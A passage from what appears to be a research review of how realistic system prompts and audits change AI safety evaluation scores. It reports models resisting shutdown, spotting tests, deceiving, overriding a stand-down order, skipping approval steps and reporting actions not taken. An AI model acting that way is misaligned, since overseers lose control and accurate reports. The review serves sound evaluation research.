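Kissane and colleagues also examined how the judge identified the generated audits. They took one reward-hacking seed, whose only guidance on configuration was to give the target "a normal system prompt", and read the judge's reasoning in cases where it had correctly picked out the audit. They chose four recurring reasons and used another model to count them. With the library available, the judge cited an audit being "too clean" much less often, and cited unrealistic users and artificial pressure less often too. It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated environment to keep track of.

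The "too clean" complaint fits the idea that generated prompts lack the leftover text that real ones accumulate. However, the judge read entire transcripts, so the complaint could equally refer to code or tool output. The reasons a model states also may not be what determined its choice. Evaluators can treat the complaint as a lead, but they would need to compare the prompt texts directly to confirm it.

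Real material helped much less when the situation itself looked like a test. In a shutdown scenario, the target is alerted that a newer model is about to replace it and can prevent this. Kissane and colleagues used Sonnet 4 as the target because it had often resisted shutdown in earlier work. With Petri's original seed, the win rate against a mixed set of real transcripts stayed near 0% even with the library. A more detailed and plausible seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the library raised it only to 19.3%.

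One reason is that the judge also mistakes real conversations for tests. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare pairs of real transcripts, it tended to label WildChat conversations with harmful requests as tests and Claude Code sessions as real. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. A system prompt copied word for word from a live product therefore won't make an audit look real to Sonnet 4.5 if the user asks for something dangerous.

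The library consistently improved realism on three routine programming tasks where nothing in the situation itself showed that it was a test. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only three audits per task and condition.

The approach did not substantially improve the win rate on chat. Kissane and colleagues tested five single-turn scenarios about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They gave the auditor a file of real WildChat messages to imitate and showed the judge only the first user message. The experiment changed user messages, not operator prompts, but it is still a warning for anyone testing a customer-support product, where much of the evidence that a conversation is real comes from how the customer writes.

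### How far to trust the realism win rate

In a research mentoring programme in spring 2026, Achu Menon tested whether the order of the two transcripts affects the judge's choice. Menon generated ten Petri audits, five about shutdown and five about scheming against oversight, and paired each with ten WildChat conversations. Sonnet 4.5 picked the audit as more realistic 30 to 43 percentage points more often when the audit came second. For Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. In one pair, Sonnet 4.5 described the same transcript as a carefully constructed evaluation when it came first and as genuine research work when it came second.

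Balancing the order removes the advantage of either position, but it doesn't help the judge tell audits from real sessions. A judge that recognised a third of audits and chose the second transcript in every other pair would produce a win rate of 33%, close to the 32.8% that Kissane and colleagues reported. Their figure could therefore come from a judge that guesses most of the time, and it doesn't show that a third of the audits were more lifelike than real sessions. The increase from 4.6% would still be meaningful, because an audit that the judge has to guess about is harder to spot than one it recognises in either position.

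Menon also had the judges rate each transcript separately from 0 to 10. No audit scored higher on average than any real conversation, which predicts a win rate of 0%. In pairs with the order balanced, however, Sonnet 4.5 preferred the audit 28% to 45% of the time, and Opus 4.5 4.4% to 7% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 showed the order effect again on audits made with the library of real material. In a pilot of 50 comparisons, Opus 4.5 recognised all the library-based audits, even when they came second. Menon used few transcripts and two judges from one developer, so the exact figures may not generalise, but they show that the win rate depends heavily on how good the judge is.

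The win rate also doesn't measure predictive validity. A target could recognise an audit and still behave as it would in use, or it could mistake an audit for real use when the audit omits the situations in which it fails. The win rate is useful for checking whether an audit still contains obvious giveaways, but finding out whether scores changed requires comparing the scores.

### Putting the target inside a product

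The auditor in the previous experiment could rewrite the real prompts it found. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute fixed the configuration in advance. They intercepted the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers and used them to build an imitation of it, with a detailed system prompt and a set list of tools. The imitation represented a version of Claude Code that Anthropic might use internally. Its system prompt is synthetic by this report's definition, because no product ran it, but it follows a real product much more closely than a prompt the auditor makes up.

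Sonnet 4.5 judged the new setup less test-like than ordinary Petri in 74% of comparisons. Souly and colleagues also took tasks from their institute's Claude Code sessions, reran them in the new setup and asked models to tell the reruns from the originals. Most models did no better than chance, and the best reached 62% accuracy. Models did much better when the scenario offered a chance to sabotage safety research, and they often cited the high stakes as the reason for their judgment.

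Souly and colleagues use this contrast to separate suspicion caused by the environment, such as fake-looking tool results, from suspicion caused by the task. Suspicion caused by the task may not make a forecast less accurate, because the model may be just as suspicious when real users give it the same alarming task. But this holds only if such tasks are about as common in the test as in deployment.

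The study can't show whether the new configuration changed the rate of sabotage, because it found none. An automated grader flagged a few transcripts, but the ones that people reviewed were all false alarms. Refusals were common in Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, but they depended mainly on the purpose of the research. Refusal rates also changed when Souly and colleagues edited the auditor's instructions, which the targets never saw. After they removed a line telling the auditor to find misalignment, along with some related guidance, the pre-release Opus 4.5 refused slightly more often and Sonnet 4.5 refused less. This is relevant to rankings because the models themselves hadn't changed.

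In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) went further and ran the target inside the actual products. Their Petri add-on, DISH, takes the system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders from the coding software, but the auditor still writes the user's messages and the results of tool calls. They tested Claude models in Claude Code, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex CLI and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google's Gemini CLI. The 24 seeds were 12 coding scenarios and a reworded copy of each.

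They tested a second technique, critique refinement, separately. Before the auditor acts, another instance of the target model reads the planned action and explains how to make it look more like real use. The auditor revises it, and the target model chooses between the versions. In the main experiment, the auditor drafted four candidates at each turn, revised each of them twice and sent the winner of a knockout contest. Critique refinement applies to everything the auditor writes, including the operator prompt, so the prompts in refined audits are more realistic but still synthetic.

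For each technique, two judge models gave the target a "concerning" score for how much misaligned behaviour the audit brought out. The researchers rescaled these scores to run from 0 to 1. The win rates below compare each technique with ordinary Petri on the same seeds.

| Target | Win rate under DISH | Concerning score under DISH | Win rate under refinement | Concerning score under refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
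| Sonnet 4.6 | 9% → 21% | slightly up | 10% → 26% | up |
| Opus 4.7 | 1% → 2% | slightly down | not in main test | not in main test |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% → 3% | slightly up | 2% → 7% | up |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% → 3% | slightly down | 1% → 6% | down |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% → 3% | up (0.31 → 0.41) | 14% → 23% | up |

The DISH columns are the best available evidence on replacing generated operator prompts with real ones, because the real prompts came from the products themselves. The concerning scores stayed roughly flat except for Gemini 3.5 Flash's, which rose about one point on the judges' original ten-point scale. However, 24 seeds are too few to detect small changes, and half of them are rewordings of the other half. Even for the win rate, only Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had statistically significant gains.

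DISH also changed the tools, reminders and system prompt together, so the experiment can't isolate the prompt's effect. Each model ran only in its own developer's product, so if Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 score differently under DISH, the difference could come from the models or from the products, Claude Code and Codex CLI. The evaluator choosing between A and B needs to test both models under the same client's prompt.

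An audit can be unrealistic even when the target runs inside a real product. Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits from the first messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions, then compared the audits with the original sessions. DISH improved the win rate for three of the four targets, but not for Opus 4.7. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither DISH nor refinement alone reached a 20% win rate. These targets are newer than the ones that Souly and colleagues found near chance on a similar task, and they may be better at noticing simulated tool results. The two studies also used different methods, so their results don't establish a trend.

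### When realism moves models in opposite directions

Replacing generated system prompts with real ones preserves the ranking of models if every model's score shifts by the same amount, but can reverse it if scores shift in opposite directions. Suppose real prompts raise model A's failure rate by two points and lower model B's by two. If A's failure rate was less than four points below B's under generated prompts, it is now higher than B's. The average shift across the two models is zero, so reporting only the average would hide this change.

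Critique refinement produced shifts of this kind. On a subset of 50 seeds, ordinary Petri gave Sonnet 4.6 a concerning score of 0.23 and GPT-5.5 a score of 0.25, too close to separate the models. Refinement raised Sonnet 4.6's score to 0.35 and lowered GPT-5.5's, so an evaluator using refined audits would have preferred GPT-5.5.

Because each target's feedback shaped its own scenarios, Ahlqvist and colleagues checked whether the models had faced different audits. The audits had changed in much the same way for all three targets they examined (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5). Users stated harmful intentions less openly, pressure was lower, and the scenarios were more detailed and took longer to reach an opportunity for misbehaviour. The share of audits that ran to the 30-turn limit rose from 9% to 38% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 18% to 72% for GPT-5.5. The models responded differently to these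 changes.

Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to go along with harmful requests that looked like routine work, and the number of its transcripts with a high score for this behaviour rose from 4 to 19. In one scenario, the target is a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. The original operator prompt makes this explicit, the user asks for MDMA, and Sonnet 4.6 refused nine times. The refined prompt reads like that of an ordinary online shop, and the user writes like a customer worried about scams. Sonnet 4.6 searched for sellers and returned a ranked table, then acknowledged a turn later that it should have stopped. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 refused in the refined version too.

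Many of GPT-5.5's high scores in ordinary Petri came from drastic action that nobody had asked for. In another scenario, the target monitors emissions at a power station and can alert the regulator. The ordinary audit included falsified figures, an order to stand down and a deadline an hour away. GPT-5.5 overrode the order and sent a second alert. In the refined audit, the plant had breached no permit limit and the manager was still reachable. GPT-5.5 raised one authorised alert and left the rest to management. The number of transcripts with high scores for unprompted initiative fell from 13 to 5.

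Some refined prompts given to Opus 4.8 contained approval steps, such as a rule that the target's manager reviews anything it sends to senior staff. Opus 4.8 sometimes skipped these steps, and in longer tasks it reported actions it had not taken. The original prompts for the same seeds had no approval steps to skip. The refined prompts are still synthetic, but the example shows that tests with plain generated prompts can miss a failure when the prompts omit the rule a model would break.

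These changes come partly from the mix of situations and partly from how each model behaves in them, and the experiment can't fully separate the two. Refinement sometimes led the auditor away from its seed, and for GPT-5.5 the score for following the seed fell from 0.88 to 0.73. That doesn't explain the drop in GPT-5.5's concerning score, because the score fell by almost as much in audits that stayed close to their seeds (0.42 points on the ten-point scale) as it did overall (0.43). But an audit can stay close to its seed and still present a milder version of it, as in the power station example. Anthropic found something similar when it combined a realism filter with rewritten seeds in Petri 2.0. Most of the ten targets misbehaved at rates broadly similar to before, but several took less unprompted initiative, apparently because they missed or ignored opportunities that now came later and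 among mundane details.

The scores also depended on how long the auditor could keep trying. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave it 235 turns instead of 30 to try different approaches, then took the most concerning attempt that stayed close to its seed. This raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.25 to 0.37, whereas refinement had lowered it. Refinement would therefore suggest that ordinary Petri overstates how badly GPT-5.5 behaves, while the longer audit would suggest the opposite. A study that compares prompt sources has to hold both the auditor's effort and its messages constant.

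*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025), an older experiment on rewritten prompts, found large shifts, mostly towards safer behaviour. It started from 371 obviously artificial role-play scenarios. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote five versions of each that sounded more natural, and a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, picked the version that looked most like deployment. Averaged over six models, deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13.

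Most models deceived less when the prompt looked less like a test, contrary to the common worry about evaluation awareness that models behave better in tests than in use. But the rewriting also seems to have changed the task, so the fall in deception can't be attributed to realism alone. One original prompt tells the model that it is an employee spreading rumours about a co-worker, and asks for the employee's reply to a colleague. In the rewrite, the employee asks the model for help in undermining the co-worker. Deception in the original can be a matter of staying in character, but in the rewrite the model would be helping someone deceive a real person, which gives it an additional reason to refuse.

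The rewriting was also only partly successful, raising the share of prompts that looked like deployment by the probe's threshold from 14.8% to 26.4%. All of this text was role-play scenarios or user messages, and none of it was an operator prompt from a product.

The differences between models matter more here than the average. Deception fell by 39 points for Llama 3.3 70B and by under 3 for the smaller of two open OpenAI models, a change that was not statistically significant. In a ranking by deception rate, that difference would be enough to close a gap of up to 36 points between the two models. Llama's result may be inflated, because the probe used to choose the rewrites had been trained on Llama's activations. Without Llama, the changes still ranged from about 3 to 36 points.

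Whether realism raises or lowers a model's failure rate plausibly depends on what was unrealistic about the original test. If a generated scenario makes its harmful purpose obvious, a cautious model has an easy reason to refuse, and its score will be too good. Scenarios that push the model towards drastic action or cast it as a liar can make the score too bad, because they can produce failures that few real users would provoke. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite another example of a score that was too bad, from Gram, a system for auditing Google's Gemini agents. More realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave cut the sabotage it measured to almost zero. An evaluator can't correct for both errors by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, and models prone to different failures will need different corrections.

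## Experiments that change what the system prompt says

In the coding-agent audits, the system prompt changed along with the tools, the code or the auditor's messages. Other researchers have varied only the system prompt, sending the same requests under every version. They wrote or edited most of these prompts themselves, so their experiments don't directly compare generated operator prompts with real ones. But the results show which features of a prompt affect a safety score, and generated prompts only need to match real ones on those features. For example, if real prompts contain more headings than generated ones, an evaluator can ignore the difference as long as headings don't change how often models refuse.

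### Refusing more, or telling requests apart better

Suppose model A refuses 82% of harmful requests under generated prompts but only 74% of the same requests under real ones. The real prompts may have made the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or less inclined to refuse anything. The evaluator can tell which by checking how often the model refuses harmless requests under each set of prompts. If it refuses more of them under the real prompts, it has become worse at telling requests apart, but if it refuses fewer, it may be refusing less of everything.

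Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, turns this comparison into two numbers. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and FA the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

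Discriminability, d′, measures how much more readily the model refuses unsafe requests than safe ones. It is zero if the model refuses both equally often. The criterion, c, measures the model's overall tendency to comply, so a lower c means more refusals of both safe and unsafe requests. In a simple picture, each request has some level of apparent harm, and the model refuses everything above a threshold. A larger d′ means that safe and unsafe requests lie further apart on this scale, while a change in c moves the threshold.

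Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used these measures to test what changing the system prompt does. They wrote 72 short prompts in eight families, each giving the model a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking about unclear ones. Each family has prompts at three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level. A vague prompt only names the priority ("Be safety-first when responding"), an explicit one states when it applies, and an explicit prompt with a fallback adds instructions for doubtful cases.

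They tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each of the ten open-weight models received the same 850 requests (600 unsafe and 250 safe) under every prompt. The requests came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and XSTest, which pairs harmless requests that sound dangerous with unsafe ones.

Gupta and Tanwisuth report an effect size, partial eta squared, for each factor in the experiment. It is the variation that the factor accounts for, divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that no factor explains, so the values in a column don't add up to one.

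| Factor | Effect on discriminability (d′) | Effect on criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | .914 | .942 |
| Prompt family | .080 | .286 |
| Clarity of the prompt | .014 (not significant) | .188 |

The prompt family affected how willing models were to refuse much more than how well they told requests apart. The average criterion was .302 under prompts that put refusing first and .553 under prompts that put answering first, and all 13 models shifted in this direction.

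These values are easier to interpret as refusal rates. Rearranging the formulas gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(FA) = −d′/2 − c. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, a criterion of .302 gives z(H) = 0.898 and z(FA) = −1.502, so the model refuses about 82% of unsafe requests and 6.7% of safe ones. Raising the criterion to .553 gives z(H) = 0.647 and z(FA) = −1.753, so it refuses about 74% of unsafe requests and 4.0% of safe ones. The model makes more mistakes on unsafe requests and fewer on safe ones, though its ability to tell them apart hasn't changed.

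A drop in d′, by contrast, worsens both refusal rates, though the effect here is small. Average d′ was 2.46 under the answer-first prompts and 2.25 under prompts that told the model not to answer without enough information. With the criterion held at .435, that drop lowers refusals of unsafe requests from about 79% to 75% and raises false refusals from 4.8% to 5.9%. Most other differences in d′ between families were not significant, and their direction varied from model to model.

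Clearer prompts also made models refuse more. The average criterion fell from .506 for vague prompts to .363 for explicit ones with a fallback. At a d′ of 2.4, that drop raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 76% to 80% and false refusals from 4.4% to 5.9%. LLM-generated system prompts may well spell out what to do in doubtful cases more or less often than operators' prompts do. Either difference would shift both refusal rates, even if the generated prompts covered the right products.

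### What this implies for a refusal score

If these results hold for operator prompts, discriminability (d′) should carry over from synthetic to real prompts better than raw refusal rates do. If the generated prompts stress safety more than real ones do, the measured refusal rates will be too high for both unsafe and safe requests, but the estimate of d′ could still be roughly right. Calculating d′ requires both kinds of request, so a test with only harmful requests can't show whether a model refuses them because it is cautious in general or because it can tell them from safe ones.

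Rankings by refusal rate may still hold up fairly well, because the model had the largest effect on the criterion, c, too. The effect sizes imply that differences between models accounted for about 40 times as much variation in c as differences between prompt families, and about 120 times as much in d′. However, the 13 models included some very weak ones, with d′ ranging from 0.98 to 4.08, so these ratios would be much smaller for a client comparing two similar models. Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B differed by only 0.06 in d′, less than the gap between the answer-first and evidence-first prompts.

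An equal shift in every model's criterion preserves their order on each kind of error, but a score that combines the two can still reverse. Take two invented models:

| | Model A (d′ = 2.4) | Model B (d′ = 2.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion under synthetic prompts | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Unsafe requests answered | 24.2% | 14.7% |
| Safe requests refused | 4.5% | 10.6% |
| Average of the two errors | 14.3% | 12.6% |
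| Criterion under real prompts | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Unsafe requests answered | 17.1% | 9.7% |
| Safe requests refused | 7.4% | 15.9% |
| Average of the two errors | 12.2% | 12.8% |

Both criteria fall by 0.25, about the difference between the answer-first and refuse-first prompts. Model B still answers fewer unsafe requests and model A still refuses fewer safe ones, but A now has the better average, which B had before. An evaluator who reports only a combined safety score would therefore see the models' ranking reverse.

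Real models probably won't all shift by the same amount. Gupta and Tanwisuth fitted a statistical model with no interaction between model and prompt, which treats any differences between the models' shifts as unexplained variation. They report that the criterion shifted in the same direction for nearly all the models, but they don't report how much the size of the shift varied.

The experiment also covers a narrow range of prompts. Each is one to three sentences long and sets a single priority, whereas a deployed prompt may combine a role, a tone and dozens of rules. Gupta and Tanwisuth leave open whether their findings extend to such prompts. To save money, they also based the refusal analysis for each of the three frontier models on only 28 to 30 XSTest requests. When they restricted all 13 models to the same 28 requests, prompt family still affected the criterion more than discriminability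 (.215 against .060). But only eight of those requests were unsafe, so the d′ values for the newest models are rough.

The grader adds further uncertainty. Llama-3.1-8B sorted the replies into six behaviour types without seeing the requests, and one human rater agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 replies (68.6%). Most disagreements were about replies that declined part of a request and offered something safer. The rater called 21 replies refusals, and the final labels agreed on 18 of them, which gives more confidence in d′ and c.

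Measured refusal rates also depend on how the grader treats clarifying questions. Such questions made up 47.4% of replies under prompts that asked for clarification and 32.3% under the other families. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted these replies as non-refusals and saw a small change in refusal rates, but an evaluator who counted them as refusals could see a large one.

### The number of rules

Operators care whether a model follows their own rules, as well as how it handles harmful requests. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied these rules, or guardrails, in real operator prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat, where people publish custom assistants. The prompts contained an average of 5.1 guardrails, and GPT Store prompts tended to have more than HuggingChat prompts.

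This average may not be typical of operator prompts. Mu and colleagues removed extremely long prompts, prompts with no identifiable guardrails and prompts for assistants that relied on file uploads or custom connections to other software. Many of the assistants are hobby projects, such as a duck in Baltimore's harbour that may answer only in quacks and gestures. A bank's prompt could easily contain several times as many rules.

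A small difference in the number of rules can noticeably change a violation rate. Suppose a model follows each applicable rule 98% of the time, independently of the others. With three rules, it breaks at least one in 5.9% of replies, and with five, in 9.6%. This difference comes entirely from the prompts, and it is about as large as the gap between models A and B in the customer-support example.

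Mu and colleagues used a stress test to measure the effect of adding rules to a system prompt. They took the real prompt of an adventure game and added between 1 and 20 if-then rules, each requiring certain text under a certain condition. Scripted user messages then triggered the rules. The pass rates of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models all fell towards zero as the number of rules grew, even though the test included no attacks, contradictory instructions or long conversations. The researchers wrote the added rules themselves, so the longer prompts are only partly real.

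They also built a test set called RealGuardrails from 14 of the collected prompts, which they edited for clarity and expanded with rules about staying on task. One prompt sets up an assistant that should only write sales emails. When a user asked for an email to Apple CEO Tim Cook about cancelling a subscription, GPT-4o declined and explained what the assistant was for, while Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email. For about half of the 239 handwritten test cases, Mu and colleagues added a list of banned words to one of the 14 prompts. Llama 3.1 8B did markedly worse on those cases, even after extra training on following system prompts.

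These models are now old, and developers have since trained newer ones to handle conflicts between operators and users. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes such training at OpenAI, which raised GPT-5-Mini's average score from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests of whether a model prioritizes the right instructions. That result concerns conflicts between instructions, not the number of rules.

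Newer models can handle more rules, but they still fail when there are enough of them. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules at once, such as required words, forbidden words and an exact number of paragraphs. A program checked every rule. The table shows how often each model obeyed all of them.

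| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

Models could score zero at 80 rules and still have followed most of them. If Sonnet 5 obeyed each rule independently, its results imply that it followed each rule 99.4% of the time with 10 rules, 98.6% with 20 and 96.5% with 40. Even at 96.5%, only about 6% of essays would be perfect with 80 rules. Most of the decline from 10 rules to 40 comes from the lower success rate per rule, rather than from the number of rules alone. At a constant 99.4% per rule, 77% of essays would still be perfect with 40 rules, but only 24% were. Adding rules seems to have made each one harder to follow, though the independence assumption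 is rough and a few difficult rules could account for many of the failures.

How replies are scored matters as much as the number of rules. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, gave GPT-4o mini lists of simple word substitutions and found that it could follow about 37 or 38 of them while making 95% of the individual replacements correctly. At that rate, a text in which each of 38 rules applied once would be entirely correct only about 14% of the time. The same performance could therefore be reported as a model that "can follow 38 rules" or one that usually fails with 38 rules.

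The number of rules can also affect how well a test ranks models. In Eliav's experiment, Sonnet 5 was slightly ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash with 10 rules and behind it with 20 and 40. Each score comes from 160 essays, so this reversal could be chance. The effect is clearer with 80 rules, where all the models score close to zero and the test hardly separates them. If real prompts have about 15 rules that apply at once, generated prompts with 80 would be harder but little use for choosing a model.

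All of Eliav's rules apply to every essay, but an operator's rule may apply only to some messages. A furniture shop's rule about refunds, for example, matters only when a customer asks for one. A real prompt with 40 rules may have three or four that apply to any given message, so the table probably understates how often models would follow all the applicable rules under such a prompt. An evaluator comparing generated prompts with real ones should therefore count the rules her test messages trigger as well as the total.

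Kutomanov's survey of earlier work describes AgentIF, a test set that combines the complete system prompts of real agent applications with user requests. The best model tested followed all the instructions in fewer than 30% of cases. On AdvancedIF, which uses dialogues written by experts, GPT-5 met every criterion in 77.9% of cases on average. The lower score on AgentIF is consistent with real prompts being harder, but the two tests also differ in their models, tasks and grading, so the gap can't be attributed to where the prompts came from.

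Differences in grading can be large enough to produce such a gap. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which models received ten instructions at once. A judge model marked 65.7% of the answers as following all ten, while a program marked only 21.3%. A program can often check generated rules easily, but real ones, such as staying on topic, usually need a judge. Comparing program-checked scores under generated prompts with judge-marked scores under real ones could therefore make the real prompts look easier than they are. Judge models can be much more accurate when given specific criteria. Mu and colleagues gave theirs separate instructions for each system prompt, listing its guardrails, and it agreed with their own labels on 94% of 134 replies.

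### Format and placement

Eliav also varied the format and location of the rules. Each list was written as Markdown (plain-text markup with headings and bullets), plain text, prose or a table, and appeared in either the system prompt or the user's message.

Switching between Markdown and plain text changed the share of rules followed by at most five percentage points in either direction, and by less than three in most cases. If a generator uses bullet points more than operators do, this alone probably won't invalidate the scores of most models. But with 40 rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash followed 18 percentage points fewer of them when they were in prose than when they were in plain text, while no other model changed by more than one point. Many of its failed replies contained a fragment of what looked like internal checking instead of an essay. Averaging over the five models would hide most of this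 effect, and tests using a generator that always writes lists would miss it entirely.

Placement affected most of the models, but not in the same direction. When 160 rules were moved from the system prompt to the user's message, the share followed rose 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It fell 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, with no clear change for Sonnet 5. Results with instructions in the user's message therefore don't reliably predict results with identical instructions in the system prompt. An evaluator who puts an operator's rules in the user's message could change which of two models scores higher.

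### When the choice of prompt hardly matters

Some tests give similar scores under quite different system prompts. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that store facts about a user and insert them into the system prompt of later conversations. They measured how often a model brings up a stored fact where it is irrelevant (cross-domain leakage) and how often stored beliefs make it agree with the user when it shouldn't.

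Their main prompt was based on ChatGPT's. To check whether this choice mattered, they reran 50 samples of each kind on five models with two other prompts modelled on Claude's and Gemini's, after cutting instructions irrelevant to the test. These prompts are close to real operator prompts, though they configure general assistants rather than a bank's or a shop's product.

| Model | Leakage, ChatGPT-style prompt | Leakage, Gemini-style prompt | Leakage, Claude-style prompt |
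|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 16% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38% | 38% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 56% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 62% | 52% | 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 74% | 64% | 64% |

Pulipaka and colleagues found no systematic effect of the prompt. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick swapped ranks between the ChatGPT-style and Gemini-style prompts (Kendall's tau = 0.8). But with 50 samples, even the 12-point increase for Sonnet 4.5 could be chance, so these results can't rule out moderate effects. The results for unwarranted agreement are even less informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast failed on every sample under all three prompts, so their scores couldn't show whether one prompt was worse than another.

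When Pulipaka and colleagues replaced each user's stored facts in the same system prompts with facts from another sample, the rate of unwarranted agreement fell by 53 to 88 percentage points, depending on the model. The facts that the model might misuse therefore mattered far more than the general instructions about how to be an assistant, which had little effect.

Instructions about how to use those facts also changed the results. A restrictive version told models to ignore stored facts unless strictly necessary, which reduced failures but also made models miss facts that would have helped. A version refined by an automatic search balanced the two better by asking the model to judge whether each fact was relevant. Most of that improvement came from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the other three models still agreed with users far too often. Adding such instructions to a prompt would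 therefore widen the gap between models.

### When it determines the score

Litvak (2026) reports a much stronger effect of the prompt in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*. He tested 11 models as email assistants that decided, without a person checking, whether to follow the links in a message. He gave each model ten prompt strategies, all written for the study. GPT-4o mini let through under 1% of phishing emails with a prompt that put security first and 97% with one that put efficiency first.

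The effect of added caution on legitimate emails also differed greatly between models. The same added instruction increased the share wrongly blocked by 2.6 percentage points for one model and by 65 for another. An evaluator who tested both models without that instruction would not have seen this difference. More specific instructions sometimes reduced detection. Some models that already did well with general safety advice had phishing detection rates up to 19 percentage points lower when a prompt told them to look for particular signs. This may be an exception to Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that prompts mainly move the criterion, because an instruction about which evidence to use can change how well a model tells cases apart. But the fall in detection alone doesn't prove this, since a model that blocked fewer emails overall would also catch less phishing.

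Litvak's emails were synthetic, and he warns that some of his best results depended on a regularity much less common in ordinary email. The exact rates are therefore specific to his test.

The main difference between these results and the prompt check in PersistBench is how directly the prompts addressed the decision being scored. Litvak's prompts told models how to weigh security against efficiency, which was the trade-off being scored. The three assistant-style prompts in PersistBench differed mostly in matters unrelated to stored facts. Gupta and Tanwisuth's prompts addressed refusal only briefly, and their effects fall between the two. A generated system prompt could therefore be a good substitute for a real one on one score but not on another. For example, a generated airline prompt that gets the tone and products right but omits the rule on compensation may give an accurate rate of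 harmful replies but an inaccurate rate of broken promises to customers.

How much a system prompt changes the refusal rate also depends on how borderline the requests are. If a model refuses 99.4% of a set of blatantly harmful requests, raising its criterion by 0.25 lowers that to 98.8%, a change that few tests would detect. If it refuses half of a set of borderline requests, the same shift lowers the rate to 40%. Refusal scores on blatant requests can therefore agree closely between synthetic and real prompts only because almost any prompt would give the same result. To find out whether generated prompts affect a model as real ones do, an evaluator needs requests near the boundary between those the model refuses and those it answers.

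## Forecasts checked against deployed traffic

The experiments so far compare one laboratory score with another. A strict test of prediction requires forecasting a model's failure rate before release, then counting the failures in its real conversations. Hardly anyone except model developers can do this, because they hold the conversations. Williams and colleagues did it at OpenAI with ChatGPT traffic. Their evidence compares whole user conversations in one product, not operator prompts from many products, but it is the most detailed public record of how well a safety test forecasts behaviour in use.

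### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. For GPT-5.4, they drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2. They cut each conversation off right after the chosen message and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply.

An automated audit searched these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet. The researchers then set a grading instruction for each kind on their list, and another model, GPT-5 Thinking, applied it to only the new reply. The share of replies it marked as harassment, for example, became the forecast of GPT-5.4's harassment rate. After the release, the same grader used the same instructions on replies from GPT-5.4's own conversations to measure the real rate.

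Using the same grader for the forecast and the deployed traffic keeps a harsh or lenient grader from creating a gap between forecast and outcome. But the comparison then can't reveal the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all harassment, both rates are half what they should be and the forecast still looks accurate.

The study tracked 20 categories. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's result or claiming to work in the background. The data came from about 1.3 million conversations in four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All the models were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they reply.

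Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. Williams and colleagues worked out the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when the outcomes already existed. For GPT-5.4, they registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved their simulation after the model's release, and registered a final set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

### Which failures became more common

A developer deciding whether to release a model may only need to know which failures will increase. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of large changes much better than OpenAI's Challenging Prompts did. In 13 cases, the real rate of one of nine kinds of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Over all 20 categories, the simulation was right in 84%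 of the cases with a change that large.

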